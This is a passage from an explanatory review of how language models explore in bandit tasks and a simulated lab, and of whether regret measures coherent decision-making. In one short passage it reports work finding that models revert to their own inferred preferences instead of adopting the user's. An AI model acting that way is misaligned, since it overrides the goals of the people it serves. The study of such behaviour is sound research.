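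This supports the researchers' view that the models are willing to explore but can't identify informative experiments. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the added exploration came from the tool's own recommendations of candidates.

The models also overreacted to new results. The direction of a Bayesian agent's next update should be unpredictable, because an agent that expected its next result to raise its estimate would already have raised it. The models' beliefs moved too far and in partly predictable directions, with the largest swing after the first batch. Overreacting to an early success could itself keep a model close to that success.

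Staying close to good candidates isn't always harmful. Removing the past results had mixed effects on performance, possibly because small changes to a good candidate work well on some datasets. No version of the models beat the best statistical method on average across the datasets.

### Wellocate: re-test or try something new

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) measured how language models divide a limited number of noisy measurements. Their simulated laboratory, Wellocate, has 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20. An agent gets 15 rounds of four measurements and can use each of the 60 to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. It then names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value. Testing a poor candidate uses up a measurement but, unlike in an ordinary bandit, does not itself lower the score.

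Readings have a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. Only the top 7% of candidates work. If the agent orders one of the others, the program prompts it for a replacement, and after three rejected replacements it loses the slot. About 15% of orders for working candidates fail at random. The agent starts with a candidate worth 6.87, and the best is worth 8.76.

Re-testing helps an agent avoid choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. If two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.5, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order 27% of the time. Four readings of each reduce this to 11% but use eight slots instead of two.

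Karim and Keon divide the final shortfall into two parts. If $v^*$ is the best value available, $v_m$ the true value of the best candidate the agent measured and $v_p$ the true value of its final pick, then

$$v^* - v_p = \underbrace{(v^* - v_m)}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{(v_m - v_p)}_{\text{selection loss}}.$$

Exploration loss is high if the agent never measured the good candidates, and selection loss is high if it measured a good candidate but picked a worse one.

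For comparison, the researchers wrote simple search scripts. One, the guessing rule, re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the remaining tests on untried candidates that differ from it by one letter. Another, the model-guided rule, estimates how much each letter contributes in each position, tests the candidates with the best predicted values, and re-tests the best ones at the end.

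The first four columns of numbers below are for a computer-generated landscape (a landscape is a table of the true values of all candidates). The last two columns give the final picks on landscapes from measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ.

| Player | Re-tests (% of slots) | Final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Pick, GB1 | Pick, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9 | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 4.78 | 1.89 |
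| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0 | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1 | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 6.36 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8 | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 6.09 | 2.05 |
| Model-guided rule | 37.6 | 7.93 | – | – | 5.61 | 1.89 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their slots to re-test candidates. They picked well among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured too few to find the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as well as the guessing rule, but then often chose a candidate that had looked good by chance. In 78% of its campaigns on the generated landscape, its final pick had been measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

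All five models did worse than the scripts on the generated landscape. They made 40% to 47% of the possible improvement over the starting candidate, compared with 53% for the guessing rule. But Karim and Keon chose the best number of re-tests for this rule after seeing how each setting performed. With no re-tests, it would have scored 7.71, about the same as the models.

On the proteins, the best candidates differ more in value, so a single reading usually ranks them correctly. The best scripts spent at most 1% of their slots on re-tests. Sol reduced its re-tests to 19% on GB1 and 24% on PhoQ, and its picks were slightly better on average than the guessing rule's. However, Sol named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns, and when the researchers allowed for such repeats, chance could explain the difference on both proteins.

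The researchers scrambled the proteins' letters to prevent models from recalling published results. When given the real letters, Opus 4.7 named the best GB1 variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns.

### What a list of untried candidates changes

Noisy readings were only part of the reason for the heavy re-testing. In a separate one-round test, the models were told that readings were exact, so a re-test could reveal nothing new. Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its choices to repeat a measurement, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%. The risk of losing slots to rejected candidates wasn't the main reason either. When rejections didn't use up slots, these models still spent at least three quarters of their slots on re-tests.

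Karim and Keon tested three aids. A summary of past readings and a description of how the landscape works each changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. The third aid, a list of ten untried candidates similar to the agent's best ones, reduced that share by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1.

The list made the largest difference on GB1. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. The list raised the true values of their picks by more than three points. The benefits were much smaller on the generated landscape. Gemini 2.5 Flash's best measured candidate improved by 0.17, but its selection loss rose by 0.13 because it had more candidates and fewer readings of each.

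These results suggest that the three models re-tested old candidates because they couldn't generate promising new ones. The program that wrote the list ranked its suggestions with a simple statistical model, so it did part of the exploring for the three models. The list had no detectable effect on Sol's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro instead needed more re-testing. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns, using the last round to re-test its top three candidates, but this recovered only about 23% of its selection loss. By then it had dozens of candidates it had measured only once, too many to re-test in four slots.

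A small network trained by reinforcement learning on other generated landscapes beat all five language models on this one. It rarely re-tested its leading candidates, so its advantage probably came from choosing better candidates to measure. It did clearly worse than Sol on GB1.

### More reasoning and stronger models

The main Wellocate results don't measure the models' best performance. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 ran with reasoning off, and Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their lowest reasoning setting. None had tools or any memory beyond the history in the prompt.

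Karim and Keon repeated part of the experiment with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at medium reasoning effort. The share of re-tests fell by 7.5 to 12.4 percentage points, and the models measured about four to seven more candidates per campaign. But the true values of their final picks fell by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse.

This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents search with unfamiliar tools, higher reasoning effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 3.4 to 5.0 completed tasks out of five, and from 1.25 to 4.9 when the environment changed during the test. More reasoning led to fewer failed searches. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve the training of AI models, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. At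 low effort, agents mostly adjusted settings. The benefit came mainly because agents attempted more ambitious changes, and the typical cost of exploration per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) is closer to Wellocate, because its agent also chooses which candidates to test. The agent's final regret was about the same whether reasoning was off, low, medium or high. On a chemical reaction task, it started slightly better with reasoning off, possibly because longer reasoning led it to doubt good advice in the prompt. At every setting, the agent had to give a reason for each choice and had a statistical model supporting its search, so the comparison may understate how much reasoning helps an unaided model.

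Tests of the strongest current models show large differences between them, but none isolates exploration. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) scores the intervals that agents submit after running experiments. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1.4 times worse at maximum effort than at its default setting, but 60 of its 66 runs at maximum effort hit the token limit, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents have to discover how simulated worlds work without being told what form the answer takes. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. DeepSeek and Kimi used nearly as much of their budgets as Astra (90% versus 93%) but solved only about a third as many worlds.

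## What low or high regret says about coherence

An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under one consistent set of beliefs. A coherent agent can still have high regret, and some choices that no belief would justify are compatible with very low regret. Low regret therefore doesn't show that an agent is coherent, though Buzaglo and colleagues, for example, describe low external regret as behaving rationally. Comparing an agent's choices with each other or with its stated beliefs reveals more about coherence.

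### Beliefs, plans and dominated actions

A coherent agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each way $\theta$ that the environment might work. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as its history $h$ grows. It then follows the plan $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k u_k \;\Big|\; \theta, \pi\Bigr],$$

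where $u_k$ is the utility it gets $k$ rounds from now. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 for an agent that cares equally about early and late rewards, and smaller for an impatient one. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, but the same prior, utilities and discount factor have to account for all of the agent's choices.

An action is dominated if another available action yields more whatever happens. In a single choice with known payoffs, taking a dominated action is always incoherent, because the other action has a higher expected payoff under any belief. A random mixture of other actions can also dominate an action. Suppose one action yields 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between them yields 0.5 on average in either state. A third action that always yields 0.4 is therefore never the best choice, even though neither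 of the other two beats it in both states.

Checking whether an action is dominated is a nearly exact test of whether a single choice is coherent. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) note in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* that in two-player games, every action that survives the repeated removal of dominated actions is a best response to some belief about the other player.

In a game of many rounds, however, a coherent agent may choose an action that is dominated within one round. The action may provide information, like the eleventh arm in Arumugam and Griffiths's experiment, or influence an opponent, like cooperation with a tit-for-tat player. Choosing a dominated action shows incoherence only if the action has no such later benefit.

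### A coherent agent that abandons the better arm

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm gives 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round.

Each success on the second arm multiplies the odds that it has the higher rate by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The odds depend only on the difference between the two counts, so they are $(3/7)^d$ after $d$ more failures than successes.

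When failures lead by one, the probability of the higher rate is 0.3 and the next pull has an expected reward of 0.42. That is less than the safe arm's reward, but the pull may still be worthwhile for its information. Suppose the agent keeps pulling this arm until that lead grows by one. Compared with the safe arm, this plan gains 1.31 in present value if the rate is 0.7 and loses 0.39 if it is 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.12. When failures lead by two, the probability of the higher rate is only 0.155, and the same plan has an expected loss of 0.13. Planning to continue for longer is worse still, so the agent should switch to the safe arm.

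If the true rate is 0.7, failures will outnumber successes by two at some point with probability $(3/7)^2$, or about 18%. Pulling the safe arm gives no information about the other one, so the agent never goes back, and its regret grows by 0.2 per round from then on. An experimenter would record a suffix failure, even though the agent made the best choice given its beliefs in every round.

Economists have known about this effect for decades. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treats a seller's choice of price as a bandit problem. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who discounts future profit and chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand.

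Harrison and colleagues give an example of a seller who doesn't know whether the probability of a sale at price $p$ is $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so a seller who settles on that price learns nothing more about which is true. They credit McLennan with showing in 1984 that even an optimal seller's prices can converge to such a point, and they call discounting crucial to that analysis.

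### How much a long horizon changes

The next table shows how the agent with the safe arm should behave under different goals. For the fixed-length games, the thresholds apply to the early rounds, when nearly all the failures happen.

| What the agent maximises | Failures must lead by | Chance of dropping the arm when it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | 1 | 43% |
| All future rewards, discounted by 0.9 per round | 2 | 18% |
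| Total over 100 rounds | 4 | 3% |
| Total over 1,000 rounds | 7 | 0.3% |

The prompts in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper give the number of rounds and set the goal of maximising total reward, with no discount. An agent that accepts this goal can't use impatience to justify giving up on a button early. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave up on the best button in more than 60% of its 500-round games. This rate isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because the game had five buttons and the prompt gave no prior, but it is far higher than one would expect from a patient agent with a reasonably open mind.

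A patient agent, one that maximises the undiscounted total reward, has no more regret on average over its own prior than any other method, including UCB. Expected regret in a bandit can't be negative, so high regret in one bandit can't be offset by negative regret in another. If the prior gives probability $w$ to the actual bandit and UCB's average regret over that prior is $B$, the agent's regret in the actual bandit is therefore at most $B/w$, or ten times UCB's average when $w = 0.1$. Since $B$ grows sublinearly, the agent's regret can keep growing linearly as games get longer only if its prior practically rules out the actual bandit.

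Work on pricing and bandits supports the same conclusion. Harrison and colleagues found two simple pricing rules whose expected shortfall stays below a constant however long the seller uses them. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) cites a proof by Lattimore that the Gittins index has regret of the lowest possible order. This index scores each arm by its value to a Bayesian agent, including the value of what a pull would reveal. The result can't hold for every agent with a fixed discount factor, since the agent in the example abandons the better arm in 18% of cases.

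A patient, coherent agent can still have high regret if it misjudges its opponent. The loss sequence from Park and colleagues always penalises the action the agent is more likely to choose. An agent that firmly believes each action's losses come from a fixed distribution will usually put all its weight on one action, so its regret on this sequence grows linearly. The agent may still be coherent despite this false belief. In repeated games, even accurate beliefs can lead to high external regret, as they do for a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat.

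### Low regret with a dominated action

Now suppose a game of 100 rounds alternates between two states, L and R, and a player has three actions.

| Action | Payoff in L | Payoff in R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The player notices the alternation and plays c in L and b in R. It earns 45 + 50 = 95. The best fixed action, a or b, would have earned 50, so the player's external regret is −45.

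Yet a pays 0.1 more than c in both states, so no belief about the state could justify playing c. External regret doesn't show this mistake because the player gained so much by predicting the state. Swap regret does, because replacing every c with a would have earned 5 more. In general, if one action pays at least $\delta$ less than another in every state, a player who uses it $n$ times has swap regret of at least $n\delta$.

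The same thing can happen between two players who both have no regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2013) give an example in *No-regret dynamics and fictitious play*. Two players each earn 1 if they coordinate on A or on B and 0 if they don't. Each action also has an inferior copy, which always pays $\varepsilon$ less than the original. Suppose both players use the copy of A in half the rounds and the copy of B in the other half, always matching. Each earns $1-\varepsilon$ per round, while playing only A or only B would have earned 0.5. If $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5, neither player has positive regret, although both play only dominated actions.

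But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that a broad class of no-regret algorithms stops playing dominated actions. While an algorithm in this class has positive regret, it chooses only actions that would have earned more than its own play so far. As its largest regret shrinks towards zero, these actions come ever closer to being best responses to the opponent's average play, and a strictly dominated action can't come arbitrarily close. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) similarly shows that "mean-based" algorithms, which rely on each action's average payoff so far, play dominated actions in at most a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. These proofs depend on the algorithm's rule for choosing actions. The rule a language model follows is usually unknown, and low regret in a transcript isn't enough to place the model in either class.

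By the strict definition, even the standard benchmark algorithms aren't coherent. In the last round of a bandit, information has no further use, so a coherent agent picks the arm with the higher expected reward. Thompson sampling still randomizes its choice. If one arm has had six successes in ten pulls and the other four in ten, it picks the worse-looking arm about one time in five. This loses little reward on average, so regret stays low.

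### What swap regret adds

Swap regret is a better test for dominated actions, but it isn't a general test of coherence. It penalises cooperation with tit-for-tat just as external regret does, and it also grows for the Bayesian agent that switches to the safe arm. It can also miss mistakes. In the game with states L and R, a player who uses action a in half the rounds of each state and action b in the other half has zero swap regret, but earns 50 when following the alternation would have earned 100.

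Low swap regret protects an agent from a form of exploitation. Collina and colleagues call an algorithm non-manipulable if an opponent can't gain in the long run by changing strategy over time instead of committing to one fixed mixture of actions. With one learner and one opponent, the no-regret algorithms with this property are exactly those with no swap regret. With several learners, the group can be open to manipulation even if each learner has no swap regret.

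These guarantees also constrain play only weakly in short games, because they describe the limit as the number of rounds grows. Buzaglo and colleagues list bounds of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for external regret and $\sqrt{NT \log N}$ for the swap regret of a standard algorithm, where $N$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 10 and 18 for three actions and 100 rounds. The player who used c in half the rounds had a swap regret of 5, and using it in all 100 rounds would have given only 10. An algorithm could therefore play a dominated action throughout a typical experiment and still satisfy its guarantee.

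Removing dominated actions one after another can take much longer. Wu and colleagues use George Akerlof's used-car market as an example. An average car is worth 500 dollars to buyers, who can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay more than that. Owners of the best cars then leave, which lowers the average to 250 dollars and drives out owners of medium cars. Once prices above 500 dollars are eliminated, some lower prices become dominated too. Wu and colleagues prove that standard no-regret algorithms, and algorithms with no swap regret, can need exponentially many rounds to finish this kind of step-by-step elimination if they see only noisy rewards for their own actions. Their alternative algorithm gives old rewards less and less weight, and needs only polynomially many rounds when all players use it.

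An agent can fail to complete such a chain and still be coherent. For example, a buyer who believes good cars are still for sale may coherently offer too high a price. Ruling that out requires further assumptions about what the buyer knows about the sellers.

### Testing choices against each other

A change that carries no information shouldn't affect a coherent agent's choice unless the agent is indifferent. Llama 3.1 70B's preference for actions labelled A is therefore better evidence of incoherence than a high regret score, especially because it led the model to choose actions with lower expected payoffs. A change in behaviour after rewording is weaker evidence when the words could be informative. An agent might reasonably expect different success rates from advertisements than from coloured buttons, so it could play differently in those two settings while holding one consistent prior.

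A second kind of evidence is an action that contradicts the agent's own calculations, as when Gemma 2 worked out the UCB values and then ignored them. This went against its instructions but isn't incoherent in itself, because UCB values aren't expected utilities.

Sun, Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Their prompts list past cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and then describe a new case. In one conversation, the model estimates the probability of a positive outcome. In others, it decides whether to label the case positive, given the penalties for a false positive and a false negative. They set the penalties in nine ways, so that a positive label is the better choice when the probability is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

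The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true probability $p^*$. Let $\hat p$ be the model's stated probability, $\hat a$ its choice, $a(p)$ the best choice for probability $p$, and $L(a,p)$ the expected cost of choice $a$. Regret then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a(p^*),p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a(\hat p),p^*) - L(a(p^*),p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a(\hat p),p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

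Belief loss is the payoff lost by acting on an inaccurate stated probability. The optimisation residual is the payoff lost by choosing something other than what that probability implies, and it can be negative.

Suppose a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7, so a positive label is best if the probability is above 0.3. The true probability is 0.4, but the model states 0.2. Its stated belief implies a negative label, which has an expected cost of 2.8, while the positive label has an expected cost of 1.8, so belief loss is 1. If the model chooses the positive label anyway, the residual is −1 and total regret is zero, even though the choice contradicts its stated belief.

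### GPT-5.5 and Claude with and without reasoning

GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had zero regret at every threshold when there were no features or only one. The table shows the results for harder cases as percentages of the largest possible loss.

| Model and reasoning | Total, 3 features | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Total, 5 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features |
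|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly by bringing its choices into line with its stated beliefs. It made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had small residuals with and without reasoning. With five features, the margins of error are roughly half a percentage point, so the small differences between the Claude settings mean little.

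Much of the belief loss may have come from a different assumption about the data rather than a reasoning error. In the true model, the outcome depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt doesn't mention this. A model might instead count only past cases with exactly the same features. With five features, about 50 past cases have two features present, but they are split among ten combinations, so each combination has only about five cases. When Sun and colleagues used these exact-match frequencies as the correct answer, total regret fell by 2.1 percentage points, to almost zero, for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and by 1.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Most of the regret these two models had with five features was therefore consistent with treating each combination separately, which a coherent agent could do.

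Agreement between choices and stated beliefs is a more direct test of coherence, since it doesn't depend on the true probability. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, agreement was 98.4% when the model gave its probability and its choice in separate conversations, and 100% when the prompt supplied the probability in place of the data. Without reasoning, the figures were 87.0% and 87.7%. The second figure is more informative because the model made a choice that didn't match the probability it was given about one time in eight, although choosing only required comparing two expected costs.

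The nine cost versions also allow a test that doesn't use stated beliefs. A model that assigns a case a single probability of being positive should choose the positive label at every threshold below that probability and the negative label at every threshold above it. Choosing positive at a threshold of 0.6 but negative at 0.4 would require a probability that is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. GPT-5.5 with reasoning always had a single switching point. Without reasoning, it had one in 82% to 90% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had one in every case with up to three features and in 95.5% of cases with five. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in only 44.5% of cases with five features.

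Sun and colleagues don't assume that a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on. They also averaged each stated probability over five orderings of the data, which could create some disagreement near a threshold. The switching test avoids both problems, although random variation in a model's answers can still break a pattern if the model's belief is near a threshold.

Training can lower regret without making a model more coherent. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions in a weather-warning task. Total regret fell by 18.4 percentage points, but belief loss fell by only 2.0 points, and agreement between choices and stated beliefs dropped by 11.9 points. The model's decisions improved much more than its stated probabilities did. In a medical task, the same kind of training raised agreement by 17.7 points, so it doesn't always reduce coherence.

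### Can some prior explain any run?

A single run of noisy bandit rewards can't prove that an agent is incoherent, because some prior or discount factor would justify whatever it did. For example, if the agent is certain that all arms have the same unknown success rate, it can't learn from any reward that one arm is better. Every sequence of choices is then optimal given its belief, including one that never returns to the best arm.

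Repeated tests make it much harder to defend an agent's choices as coherent, because the same beliefs have to explain every result. An agent that considers all arms identical should switch to any arm that offers a small guaranteed bonus. If it refuses the bonus whenever the arm has an unappealing name, it isn't indifferent between the arms. The experimenter can also randomize the arms' names and positions and tell the agent that they are meaningless. The agent might not believe this, but it should still trust the names less once the rewards repeatedly contradict what they suggest.

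Discounting also has testable consequences. In the example with the safe arm, dropping the other arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by two implies a discount factor between about 0.83 and 0.95. An agent with that discount factor values a reward of 1 received 20 rounds later at no more than about 0.34 now. If it turns down an immediate 0.4 to wait for that reward, no single discount factor explains both choices. The prompt must state the prior for this test to work, because an agent with a more pessimistic prior would also give up early.

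The switching test uses the same idea. A single decision at one threshold is always consistent with some probability, but nine decisions about the same case are often consistent with no single probability.

A model may also be maximising something other than the reward stated in the prompt. Sun and colleagues cite work by Yamin and colleagues, who inferred models' preferences from their beliefs and decisions and found that the models tended to revert to these preferences instead of adopting the user's. Such a model has high regret when measured against the stated reward, but its choices may still be coherent given its own preferences. Repeated choices can reveal this too, if the same preferences explain them across tasks.

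### Model, prompt or scaffold?

Coherence is a property of a rule that turns histories into choices. That rule depends on the prompt as well as the model, so changing the prompt changes the rule. If each combination of model and prompt counts as a separate agent, different choices under two wordings are no more incoherent than different choices by two people. The claim that the model itself is coherent is stronger, because it requires one set of beliefs and preferences to fit the model's choices across prompts that carry the same information.

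The bandit results are mostly about combinations of a model and a prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found only one prompt that worked, which shows that GPT-4 can be part of an agent that explores, but not that GPT-4 explores in general.

The scaffold can matter just as much. When a program calculates every arm's UCB score and the model only names the highest, the low regret is a result of the whole system. A simpler scaffold keeps the model's stated probability in the conversation when the model makes its decision. This lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's total regret on all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks, although its stated beliefs were no more accurate.

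Another of their training methods shows how much such a result can depend on the format. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for stating accurate probabilities and then acting on them later in the same conversation. On the weather task, total regret fell by 12.2 percentage points in that format but by only 0.8 when the model made its decision in a separate conversation. Agreement between beliefs and choices in separate conversations fell by 32.9 points. The model learned to make better decisions when its stated probability was in the same conversation, but not to use that belief in other conversations.

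Someone deploying an agent usually needs to test the complete system, with the prompts and tools it will use. Consistent choices under one fixed prompt may be enough if nobody else can change that prompt. If users or other agents can influence the wording, they can also influence the choices, so the test has to cover the range of wordings the system will receive.
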